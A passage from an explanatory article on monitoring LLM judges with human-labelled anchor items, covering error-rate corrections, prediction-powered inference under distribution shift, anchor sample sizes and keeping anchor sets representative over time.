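| Use the anchors' human labels alone | 75% |
| Subtract the judge's average error on the anchors | 60% |
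| Apply the share of good anchors among those accepted and those rejected | 66% |
| Adjust for the judge's two error rates | 50% |

Only the last is correct. If $p$ is the judge's acceptance rate on new answers, $q_1$ the share of good answers it accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad answers it rejects, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.50$$

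The third method is the basis of prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method is unbiased for samples of any size, provided the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. Here they come from different distributions, but the problem is hard to see because the judge's average error on the anchors is zero.

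The last method requires the judge to accept the same share of good answers, and of bad ones, in both sets. Suppose the assistant's new answers are longer and the judge accepts half of the bad ones instead of 30%. It would then accept 70% of all new answers, and the formula would estimate that 67% are good when the true share is 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the results.

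The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 good and 100 bad anchors and unlimited new answers, the 95% interval in the example is about ±9 points. Asking people to label 200 of the new answers directly would give about ±7. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough to beat direct human evaluation with the same number of labels.

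However, a company can reuse the anchors' labels every month, whereas direct evaluation needs new labels each time. If the judge changes, rescoring the anchors with the new judge gives its error rates without more human labeling.

### How many anchors to use

The number depends on the smallest shift that matters. If the change in an anchor's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting an average shift of $\delta$ in a single comparison with 80% probability, using a test at the 5% level, takes about

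$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 50 points on a 1,000-point scale, detecting a 20-point shift takes about 50 anchors, and detecting a 10-point shift takes about 200.

Sunkavalli tested this approach on essays from a Brazilian school exam, also scored out of 1,000. Five version changes moved average scores by 19 to 133 points. Rescoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The study's pre-registered plan did not include these monitoring tests.

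Using more anchor essays improves the correction of individual scores only up to a point. Without correction, the judges' typical error relative to the human scores was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error reduced this to 167 points when the average was calculated from ten essays, 162 with 30 essays, and 160 with 100. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which a single adjustment per judge cannot remove.

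### Keeping anchors representative and replacing them

The anchors should include every important kind of item in the company's traffic, so that the company can weight each kind's scores by its share of the traffic. This works only if the anchors of each kind resemble the traffic of that kind. A hand-picked set can exaggerate a change, as Zhang and Yang found with Gemma.

Anchors also need to vary in quality, because opposite shifts in the scores of weak and strong items, such as those Gemma showed, can nearly cancel in an overall average. Averaging the weak, middling and strong anchors separately would reveal these shifts. The old Gemma also used only a narrow part of its scale on the anchors. A formula for converting old scores into new ones, fitted to 24 of these anchors, failed badly on other proposals.

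Old anchors can become familiar to newer models. When Zhang and Yang asked judges to identify the research proposals, the new Qwen recognized 29% and the old one 12%. The two versions also disagreed more about recognized proposals, but these were older and more highly rated, so recognition may not be the cause. Keeping some anchors private would reduce the risk of newer models recognizing them.

Li recommends relabelling anchors periodically in case the human standard has changed. The company should then recalculate the judge's baseline. Otherwise, if raters have become stricter and give the same answers lower labels, an unchanged judge will appear to have become more lenient. The company should also keep the old labels, because comparing them with the new labels for the same answers measures the change in the raters separately.

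New kinds of traffic require new anchors. Before retiring the old ones, the company should have the same judge score both sets, so that a difference between the sets isn't mistaken for a change in the judge. Replacing part of the set at a time makes this easier, because the remaining anchors still connect the new scores to the old ones.

These experiments all used LLM judges. A company that rents a reward model could apply Li's test to win shares against fixed reference answers. Win shares lie between 0 and 1, as the bet requires. Raw rewards are unbounded, and a new offset alone could trigger the alarm.
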